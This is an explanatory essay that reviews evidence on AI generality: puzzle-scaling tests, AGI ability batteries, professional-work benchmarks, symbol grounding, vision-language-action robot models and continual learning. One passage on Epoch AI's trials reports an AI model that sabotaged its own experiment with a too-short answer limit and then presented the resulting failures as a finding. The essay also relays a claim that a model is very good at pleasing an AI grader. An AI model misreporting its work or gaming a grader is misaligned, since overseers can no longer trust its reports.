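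Results on better-known games are harder to interpret. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. Players have published a great deal of advice about that game, which the models may have learned from. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly trained for, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. That would be a striking case of transfer, but "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on similar tasks.

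### Familiar tasks with something changed

Removing a card shows whether a player depended on it. Researchers have used the same idea to test whether models understand a familiar problem or have only memorized how it usually goes.

In the best-known attempt, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023.

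The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to about zero by ten disks. Near that point they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm hardly helped. Claude could make about 100 correct moves with the disks, but it went wrong after about four moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 to solve. The researchers suspected that the web contains few worked examples of that puzzle, which would fit the Foundation's claim about knowledge.

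Alex Lawsen replied within days in a comment that credited Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that the models had lost points for failing to solve some larger river crossings that were impossible. He also argued that the models had run out of space to list their moves, and showed that they could write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. Lawsen later said that the comment had begun as a joke and contained errors.

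The output limit explains only part of the failure. At ten tokens per move, the answer for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, and the list of moves alone doesn't exceed the 64,000-token limit until there are 13 disks. Occasional mistakes are a likelier cause, since a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of making 1,023 correct moves in a row. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in July 2025 and found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could solve the puzzle in stages. But the models solved river crossings with over 100 pairs of travelers once the researchers left out the unsolvable puzzles, so a lack of worked examples can't have been much of an obstacle.

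Newer systems have dealt with the length problem. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant's AI laboratory solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. This shows that a model can carry out a known method very reliably, but it isn't evidence that a model can find a new one. Leading models can now also write and run a program for such a puzzle, as Astra did for mazes, which makes long lists of moves a poor test of reasoning.

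Keyon Vafa, whose taxi network had produced nonexistent streets in New York, ran a test that does not depend on long answers. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), he and his colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, which it learned to do extremely accurately. Newton's law explains these orbits with a single force, which is proportional to each of the two masses and falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles. A network that had learned this law should need only a little more training to output the force on each planet.

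The forces the network predicted were badly wrong. The researchers then used a program to search for the formula that best described them. It found a complicated formula that made no physical sense, and a different one for another sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned separate tricks for different cases. In the same paper, networks trained on Othello moves tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. Both results suggest that a network may learn just enough to predict the next item, without representing the whole situation that produced it.

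This shows that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, not that such networks are unable to learn one. Ziming Liu and colleagues reported in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that three changes were enough to make a similar network represent Newton's force. They had it predict positions as continuous numbers, added noise to its training data and gave it only the most recent positions. With a longer history, it could fit an ellipse to the whole orbit without representing a force. But the researchers chose these changes knowing which law they wanted the network to find, so a system facing an unknown law would not have the same help.

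### Batteries of human abilities

Another approach is to test many abilities and see whether they improve together. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, so psychologists can predict a good deal from a few scores. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on a century of such tests. Its ten abilities count equally towards the total, and 100% means matching a well-educated adult.

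| Ability (each out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven scores rose between the two models and three did not change, even though GPT-5 was far better at mathematics and reasoning. Progress in some abilities evidently did not carry over to the others. These scores are now old. A model like Astra would probably do better on the reasoning tests, because they include working out an unstated rule from feedback, which resembles what ARC-AGI-3 requires.

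The total depends on how the scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, which lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. If they instead multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, GPT-5's zero for storing memories would reduce its total to zero. Fares Fourati's compromise, proposed in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), averages over many ways of combining the scores and gives GPT-5 about 24%. A low total on this measure suggests that a system may fail at jobs that need all ten abilities, but many jobs don't require all of them.

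Google DeepMind's framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, also has ten abilities, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to judge one's own thinking). Burnell and colleagues recommend testing AI systems on unpublished tasks, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and reporting where the system falls in the human range for each ability. They don't score any models in the paper. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities whose existing tests are weakest, including learning and metacognition.

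Researchers can use batteries like these to find a system's weaknesses but not to explain its strengths. A high score on one ability could come from transfer or from extensive training on that ability alone. To tell which, researchers would need to know what changed in training between two models.

### Work that no program can grade

The third row of the Foundation's claim covers work that models know plenty about but whose results can't be checked exactly. Leading models score around 80% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data and tests to AI developers, wrote similar new tasks and did not publish them.

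| Model | Original GDPval | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every model did worse on the new tasks, and the one that scored lowest on the original tasks scored highest on the new ones. The new tasks may be harder, but the drops range from 13 to 27 points, so some models may have benefited more than others from training on tasks like the public ones. Even so, scores of around 60% on unseen tasks are much higher than one would expect if models could succeed only with an exact check.

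Scores are much lower for whole freelance projects, such as making an animation or an architectural design. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of these projects in July 2026, up from 2.5% for the best system when the test was new. Part of the increase comes from better software around the models. Many projects involve visual or 3D design, so a low score doesn't show that the lack of an exact check is the obstacle.

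Researchers at MIT collected over 60,000 ratings from workers who judged AI's attempts at text-based tasks from their own fields. MIT Sloan reports that the models did at least minimally sufficient work on 50% to 75% of the tasks, and that success fell by only six or seven percentage points when tasks became ten times longer. On METR's curve, with b at 1, the same increase in length would reduce a 50% success rate to 9%. The difference may arise because a single bug can make a program fail, whereas a long report can still be usable with several mistakes, or its reader may overlook them. Success was much less common at a higher standard, though. Fortune (2026) reports that the chance of "superior" work never exceeded 50%.

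Even the harder of these tests give a model a clear assignment. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that tasks in GDPval and the freelance test are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over a profession. Their employer, Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own work. The models must gather the context themselves and meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

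The project began in early 2026, when researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job. The models failed every task. In forecasts that Epoch AI published, he gave AI a 5% chance of being able to write a publishable article from supplied data by the end of the year, and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028. For the October trial, staff gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

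Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Even with many examples of the organization's graphics to work from, Fable produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

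*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, which included newer models. Again, no model met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

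A model can meet 82% of the requirements on average and still fail every task. If a task has 20 requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. At 98% per requirement, it would succeed about two times in three. So a modest improvement could suddenly turn many failures into successes.

The choice of tasks also makes the headline result understate what models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and the organization now partly automates that step. The trial is still good evidence about the remaining work, but it isn't evidence that models can do none of the organization's work.

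Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a more direct sign that the missing check matters. A model that could recognize good work could write ten drafts and pick the best, much as a program solver keeps the candidates that fit the examples. Without an outside check or reliable judgment of its own, a model gains much less from trying again.

Other tests of professional work rank the leading models differently. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, in which Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam and passed more than twice as often on a legal test. The first comparison is slightly uneven because Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The assignments may also suit Astra better. Each legal task comes with a detailed brief, whereas some of Epoch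 AI's tasks leave the model to infer what a good result looks like. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems, has trouble working out what its user wants and is very good at pleasing an AI grader. That would explain why the rankings differ, though his account rests largely on users' impressions.

### A measurable goal that models still missed

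The weaker "any" version of the Foundation's claim also faces a difficult case. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents knew a great deal about machine learning and could test every idea by experiment. After using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best agents achieved only 15% of the improvement that the researchers' technique produced.

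This is a single, fairly demanding technique, since most human researchers would not match a successful paper on request either. But both conditions seem to hold, so "any field" looks too strong. The time and computing needed to check ideas may explain the failure. A computer can check a short proof in seconds, while a training experiment takes far longer and its result is partly noise, so an agent can test only a few ideas and can't fully trust the results. The Foundation itself notes that many possible uses of AI are still too expensive. If cost is the main obstacle, agents with a hundred times the computing budget should come much closer to the human result. If they don't, the harder part is probably finding an idea worth testing.

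## Does general intelligence need sight, touch and action?

Most of the work researchers give language models takes place on a computer. LeCun, Sutton and Hawkins all want machines to learn from perception or action, as people do. One reason is practical, since a robot has to see what it is doing. The other is that a system trained only on words may not know what any of them stand for, which might limit how well it can think.

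### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the meaning of a machine's symbols could be intrinsic to the machine, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. A reader who looks up the character for "horse" finds other characters, and looking those up leads only to more characters, never to a horse. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that a person could return the right character every time, and seem fluent to an observer, without knowing any Chinese.

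Harnad was building on the Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which the philosopher John Searle imagined answering questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle also aimed his argument at neural networks, while Harnad criticized only programs that manipulate symbols. Harnad also thought the problem had a solution. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he wanted a system to learn from its senses to tell some basic kinds of thing apart, attach words to them, and build all other meanings from those words. So even on Harnad's view, most words don't need their own link to the senses. In his example, a child who can recognize horses and stripes, and hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognize a zebra at first sight.

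### How much of the world is in text

Defenders of language models reply that a large body of text contains far more than a dictionary does. It describes how things relate to one another, and those relations limit what the words could stand for.

Suppose a reader works out from foreign texts that city A is 300 km from B, B is 400 km from C, and A is 500 km from C. These distances fix a triangle with a right angle at B. With enough distances between dozens of cities, only one map fits, apart from rotating or flipping it. Something like this happens in language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a simple formula could recover the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a model trained only on text.

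The reader still wouldn't know which real city is A. But someone who also had a satellite photo with no labels could lay the map over it and match the cities by the shape they form. Harnad had considered a similar case, codebreakers deciphering an ancient language, and argued that they succeed only because they already know another language and the world. The reply therefore depends on whether the structure in text resembles the structure a camera would find.

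### How a model joins images to words

Leading language models now accept images as well as text. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. With squares 14 pixels wide, a picture of 448 by 448 pixels gives 1,024 lists. A small network called an adapter then converts each list to the length the language model uses for its tokens, and the model processes the converted lists together with the user's question.

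Developers train this combination on pictures with captions, using the same penalty as for text. If a picture shows a sheep, training adjusts the adapter, and often the other parts too, until woolly-looking squares make the word "sheep" more likely. This links the word to what sheep look like, which is roughly what Harnad wanted for his basic words.

The adapter can be simple. In 2022 Jack Merullo and colleagues trained only a linear map between an image encoder and a language model, leaving both networks unchanged, and the language model could then describe pictures. A linear map can do little more than rotate, stretch and mix lists of numbers, so the two networks must already have represented the world in fairly similar ways.

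### Counting shared neighbors

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that the representations inside image models and language models grow more alike as the models get larger. They suggested that this happens because the models are all converging on one shared representation of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato, who compared what we see to shadows of something more real. If the hypothesis is right, text carries much of the same structure as images.

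To measure the similarity, researchers give a set of photos to an image model and their captions to a text model. They then check whether the same items end up close together in both models. The imaginary example below has four photos and considers only each item's nearest neighbor.

| Item | Nearest photo | Nearest caption | Same? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheep | Dog | Tractor | No |
| Dog | Sheep | Sheep | Yes |
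| Tractor | Truck | Sheep | No |
| Truck | Tractor | Tractor | Yes |

The image model groups the sheep with the dog because they look alike, while the text model puts the sheep near the tractor because both captions mention a farm. The two models match on two of the four items, so the score is 0.5. Huh and colleagues' benchmark uses 1,024 captioned pictures and the ten nearest neighbors of each. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, and a score of 0.15 means an average of 1.5 of the ten neighbors are the same in both models.

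### A theorem about two observers

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an image JEPA and a text JEPA must learn the same latents, apart from a rotation. JEPAs are LeCun's preferred kind of network. Each of these JEPAs learns by giving similar latents to pairs of inputs, so what it learns depends on which inputs count as a pair.

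Suppose a world has only three scenes, each with exactly one photo and one caption: a sheep in a field, a goat in a field and a bus. Training often pairs the sheep with the goat and never pairs either with the bus. The image encoder is trained only on photos and the text encoder only on captions, but the loss depends only on how close the latents of paired scenes are and on how the latents spread out overall. The loss therefore has the same form for photos and captions, so the two encoders are solving the same problem. If that problem has only one best solution, apart from rotations, both encoders will arrive at it.

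The theorem's conditions are strict. The world must have a finite number of scenes, and every photo and caption must identify its scene completely, though in reality "a sheep in a field" fits thousands of photos. Training must find the best possible solution with unlimited data, and both encoders must pair the same scenes equally often. If their pairings differ, a second theorem limits how far the encoders can disagree. Balestriero and LeCun used SIGReg to prevent collapse in their experiments, but their proof that the solution is unique assumes a simpler safeguard. They acknowledge that none of their experiments meets all the conditions of the first theorem. That theorem also leaves out networks that predict the effect of an action, so it doesn't apply to a robot's world model.

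### Two captions of one photo

The theorem suggests a way to train text models. Two people's captions of the same photo describe the same scene in different words, so a network that learns to match them should ignore the wording. Balestriero and LeCun call such pairs "good views". Next-token prediction in effect pairs a passage with its own continuation. The two share an author and a style, which no photo can reveal, so a language model should end up using part of its representation for information that an image model can't learn.

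To test this, they trained networks with 109 million parameters on text about images from the web, some as JEPAs with good views and some by next-token prediction. A JEPA scored .109 after 21.6 million training samples, about the same as the .111 that next-token prediction reached after 900 million. The JEPA used 42 times fewer samples but only 14 times fewer tokens, because each JEPA sample contains three texts.

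After 900 million samples, the JEPA scored .184, compared with .154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. One extra training run with a different setting reached .121, but the average of all four runs was .168, still above Qwen's score.

This is a weaker test of what words alone can teach because two of the three texts for each image were captions by an AI system that had seen the picture. The third was the website's own description. In a smaller experiment without AI captions, Balestriero and LeCun used the website's description and a reworded copy of it, and the score fell from .107 to .060. Their finding that good views beat next-token prediction still holds, since they compared the two methods on the same texts. But Qwen's lower score is probably better evidence for the defenders' reply, because the model learned mostly from ordinary writing and still scored about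 15 times as high as chance. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Another of their experiments resembles Harnad's dictionary. They used a method by Dominik Schnaus and colleagues that takes thousands of photos and thousands of captions, none of which describes any of those photos. It searches for the rotation that best aligns the photos' latents with the captions' latents, much as the reader with the satellite photo matched cities by shape. The researchers then used this rotation to sort new pictures into ten kinds, such as horses and trucks. The JEPA got 86% right and Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, got 83%, compared with 10% for guessing.

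So someone with enough Chinese text and many unlabeled photos could, in principle, work out which characters mean "horse". They would still need the photos, and the method works only if the text and the photos cover similar scenes. It was also unreliable with a smaller collection of about 15,000 photos. The JEPA picked the right caption out of 1,000 only 16% of the time, and the language models in that test did barely better than chance.

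### Why agreement with an image encoder isn't understanding

The alignment score shows which things a model treats as similar, but not what the model can do with that information, so it doesn't track general ability. Balestriero and LeCun's small network scores higher than Qwen2.5-72B. But the small network turns a text into a list of numbers and can't answer a question by itself, while Qwen2.5-72B can write a program.

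A text model can also match an image encoder without matching the world. DINOv2, the encoder in most of these tests, has its own biases and errors, and even the best text model shared fewer than two of its ten neighbors. Some thinking, such as reasoning about prime numbers, has little to do with pictures.

Changes that improve alignment can even make a system worse at acting. Captions rarely mention where the camera stood, so a network aligns better with them if it ignores the viewpoint. But Balestriero and LeCun note that a system that acts through a camera has to keep track of the viewpoint.

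### Easy questions about pictures

Asking a model about images is a more direct check on its grasp of them. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (November 2026), contains 544 text and image questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

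The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and variant. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

That last result suggests that the trouble may lie in the image encoder. If the encoder doesn't record which mugs are steaming, the language model can't recover that detail by reasoning. *HueManity* (2025) found a similar problem when it tested nine multimodal models on reading letters and digits hidden in patterns of colored dots, like those in a test for color blindness. The models did far worse than both people and ResNet50, a much older image network that the researchers had trained for the task. ResNet50's performance shows that a network can learn to extract the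 characters from these pictures.

Kelly and colleagues chose their questions partly because models got them wrong. At least one of five models had to fail each original question at least once in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd for such a capable system. The exam therefore exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) partly guards against this bias by separately checking that people could answer its 2,876 visual questions, and it too found consistent weaknesses. These weaknesses may not last long, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models had improved considerably on the exam over the previous six months.

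### From pictures and words to movement

Robots have to act as well as see. Many now run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in text, camera images and the robot's state, and outputs a series of movements. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* describes this kind of model as a relative of the language model.

Google introduced the approach in July 2023 with RT-2. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter near photos of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although she appeared in none of the robot data. The model had learned who she was from the web and connected this to a movement it had learned from the robot data.

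In April 2026, the start-up Physical Intelligence described a more capable model in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). It is built on a four-billion-parameter language model that accepts images. The model receives views from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "pick up the peeler". A smaller network, the action expert, takes the larger network's internal activity as input and produces the next 50 motor commands, which cover about a second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 while the model prepares the next set.

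The action expert starts with random commands and refines them in five steps, which solves a problem with imitation. Suppose half of the human demonstrations pass a cup on the left and half pass it on the right. A network that learned the average would steer into the cup, but one that refines a random starting point will settle on one side or the other.

Ai and colleagues also wanted the robot to learn from clumsy and failed attempts, so they labeled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. When they run the robot, they ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. A second model can supply pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. These show details that are hard to put into words, such as how to hold a sleeve. LeCun considers this kind of world model wasteful because it generates whole images.

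### What was new to π0.7

π0.7 had been trained to fold laundry with small, light robot arms and to do other tasks with the UR5e, a larger pair of industrial arms, but the company had no recordings of the UR5e folding laundry. With the help of generated pictures, π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, also folding shirts with the UR5e for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%. Operators of the smaller arms had usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, but on the UR5e π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

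An air fryer was a harder test, because the company had collected no robot data on using one. π0.7 couldn't cook a sweet potato when someone simply asked it to, but it could load the air fryer when a person talked it through steps like "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a model on this coaching to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. In such cases, a human has to work out the plan first.

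In training, π0.7 had always put trash in the bin and dishes in a tub, but it could also do the reverse when told to. It often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and it succeeds 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot.

Ai and colleagues admit that they can't be sure which tasks are truly new, because their data is so varied that a similar movement may appear under another label. They reply that generalization consists of recombining familiar parts. That is reasonable for a kitchen robot, and they have some evidence that variety matters. Removing the most varied fifth of their robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. But recombining familiar parts shows only that π0.7, like the game-playing agent AdA, can adapt within a very large family of related tasks.

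### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models can now control robots without special robot training. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, nine models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, while a separate program kept it balanced. Before scoring began, each model had five practice runs per task and could save notes, so the tasks were familiar, but the room layouts and lighting were new.

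Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It had perfect results on the toy piano, abacus and conveyor belt tasks. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Grasping was the main difficulty. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between the robot's palms without using the fingers.

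Progress has been quick. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 on a scale that gives credit for unfinished tasks, up from 46 for GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier. Some failures also come from the software between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes a separate experiment with real arms in which new control tools raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five attempts in ten to all ten, and cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to four, without any upgrade to the model.

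In another test, which separates planning from handling a body, models did poorly on long jobs even without a realistic body, and worse with one. On November 28, Robots' Last Exam gave nine models 16 complete jobs in simulated places such as cafés and warehouses. In one version, the models moved a pair of free-floating grippers and a camera that could go anywhere. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of the jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. In the other version, they controlled a simulated robot with two arms and ordinary joints, and none finished a job, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. Fable did much better on short, separate tasks with everything set up in advance, completing 46 of 80.

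### Physical skill and thought

These results support the claim that physical skill requires grounding in perception and action. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* gives an example from RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra excelled at tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but had trouble inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialized robot models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Astra briefly had the highest average score, though a few more precision tasks would have changed the ranking.

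A model can evidently use a word correctly in other sentences and still fail to act on it. Artificial Analysis also told the nine models it tested that a dish was fragile, and seven broke it at least once.

It is less clear how much of this grounding must come from a robot's own experience, or whether it must come from every sense. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the engineer who created a set of challenges for household robots says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both by sight alone, after training on more demonstrations. Knowledge from the web also helps, as the Taylor Swift test showed. Researchers disagree about whether general models will make specialized ones unnecessary. In Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*,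 one doctoral student calls it "totally possible" for a single large model to both reason and move well. Another objects that Astra, which at the time had to pause for seconds before each movement, reacts too slowly to sudden changes.

Robots that excel at one physical task are still far from general. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), a robot ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds in 2026, faster than any human has, but no robot yet has the flexibility of a worker who learns new jobs as they come up.

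The claim that thought itself requires grounding is much harder to defend, at least if "thought" means solving problems. DeepSeek's network reached 71% on a difficult mathematics competition after training on text alone. People born blind reason as well as sighted people. In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind child who knew that color words apply to objects but not to ideas, and who took "look" to mean exploring with her hands. Her case shows that a person can do without sight, but it doesn't show that she could also have done without touch and hearing.

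Harnad's supporters can answer that a language model gets its grounding from the people who wrote the text, all of whom had bodies. This is true, so models should be weakest where people know things they rarely write down, such as how firmly to hold a wet plate. But it doesn't show that knowledge acquired from text is useless for reasoning. Even passing every test of ability wouldn't settle Harnad's original question of whether the words mean anything to the model itself.

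The robot failures count more against a claim of AGI under some definitions than others. Morris and colleagues require only competence at most non-physical tasks, and the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test include vision and hearing but not touch or movement. By either standard, a model that can't load a dishwasher could still qualify. Trouble reading a neon sign is a more serious problem for such a claim, because much office work involves looking at charts, forms and screens.

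## Must a general system keep learning after it is trained?

Office work depends on details that no manual covers, such as which client prefers a phone call and which spreadsheet has errors that colleagues have learned to watch for. A new employee picks these up over weeks, but a language model with fixed weights starts every job with what it learned in training, plus whatever information someone gives it.

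### Three places to keep a lesson

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) presents a test of learning at work and distinguishes what an agent stores in its weights from what it stores outside them. Outside storage includes the current context and saved notes, which have different weaknesses.

Suppose a model spends a morning learning how a company's database is organized. Its context keeps every word, but has limited room, takes more computation to process as it grows, and disappears when the conversation ends. Written notes last longer, but the model has to predict what will be useful later, and some skills are hard to write down. Training the model's weights on what it learned lets it use that knowledge without rereading anything and combine it with everything else it has learned. But training loses some of the details and can overwrite older knowledge.

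Researchers call this last problem catastrophic forgetting, and a model with only two weights can show it. The model estimates café bills by adding a weight for coffee and a weight for cake, both starting at zero. It is first trained on the price of a coffee and a cake together, $6. Each training step raises both weights equally, so they end at 3 and 3. It is then trained on the price of a coffee alone, $2. This lowers the coffee weight to 2 and leaves the cake weight at 3, so the model now prices the pair at $5 instead of $6.

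The model could have done both tasks, since weights of 2 and 4 fit them perfectly. Training would have produced those weights if the trainer had mixed the old example in with the new one, a remedy called replay. But replay requires keeping the old data and training on it again. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found the same forgetting in a real network, which lost its ability to add one to a number as it learned to add two.

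### Is a worker who can't learn on the job general?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that language models' failure to retain what they learn is a major obstacle to replacing office workers with them. He compared the problem to teaching saxophone by letting each student try once, writing down what went wrong, and giving the notes to a new student who starts from scratch. Sutton and Javed hold a similar view. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero out of ten for storing long-term memories.

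*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. The best-known patient, Henry Molaison, still scored above average on an intelligence test after the brain surgery that caused his amnesia. So a person can reason well without this kind of memory, though Molaison needed care for the rest of his life. He also got better at drawing in a mirror over several days without remembering that he had practiced, whereas a model with fixed weights would need notes to retain what it gained from practice.

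Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that models may not need to keep learning after training, because they already learn within their context and contexts can grow. Companies also retrain their models often. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A lesson trained into a new model reaches all of its users at once.

Part of the disagreement is about how much of a job fits in text. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. That is a little over a working week, so a year on the job would need about 40 such contexts or a good way to summarize them. Retraining alone doesn't solve this, because the next version of a public model won't reflect one company's habits unless the company shares its data or trains its own copy.

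### Learning while reading

A standard transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so long texts take a lot of computation. The model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) can look back directly at only the latest 8,000 tokens, and it compresses what it reads into its weights. It reads about 1,000 tokens, predicting each one from those before it. It then adjusts some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers to reduce its errors, and reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights. Those layers also contain a second set of weights that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in its original training.

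Ordinary training doesn't prepare a network to update itself as it reads. The researchers therefore have the network do this on each training text, while an outer training process changes its starting weights so that the updates work better. In a small experiment, the updates barely helped without this preparation.

The three-billion-parameter model predicted 128,000-token texts slightly better than a standard transformer and processed them 2.7 times as fast. But it found a hidden passkey in only 6% of trials, compared with 99% for the transformer. Training was also 3.4 times slower on texts of 8,000 tokens, and most training uses short texts. Some of the improvement in prediction can't come from learning while reading, because the model was already ahead before its first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights can specialize in the first part of a text, since later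 updates will handle the rest.

Google's Titans adds a separate memory network. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, turn each token into a key and a value, and the memory learns to return the value when it receives the key. Let M be the memory's weights and ℓ its squared error on the current token. The update is

S ← ηS − θ∇ℓ
M ← (1 − α)M + S

The gradient ∇ℓ measures surprise. In the simplest case, the memory is one number and the key is 1. If the memory returns 0 when it should return 10, the gradient is −20, and with θ at 0.1 the memory moves by 2. If it returns 9, it moves by only 0.2. η carries some of the surprise forward to later tokens, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising token, and α makes old memories fade.

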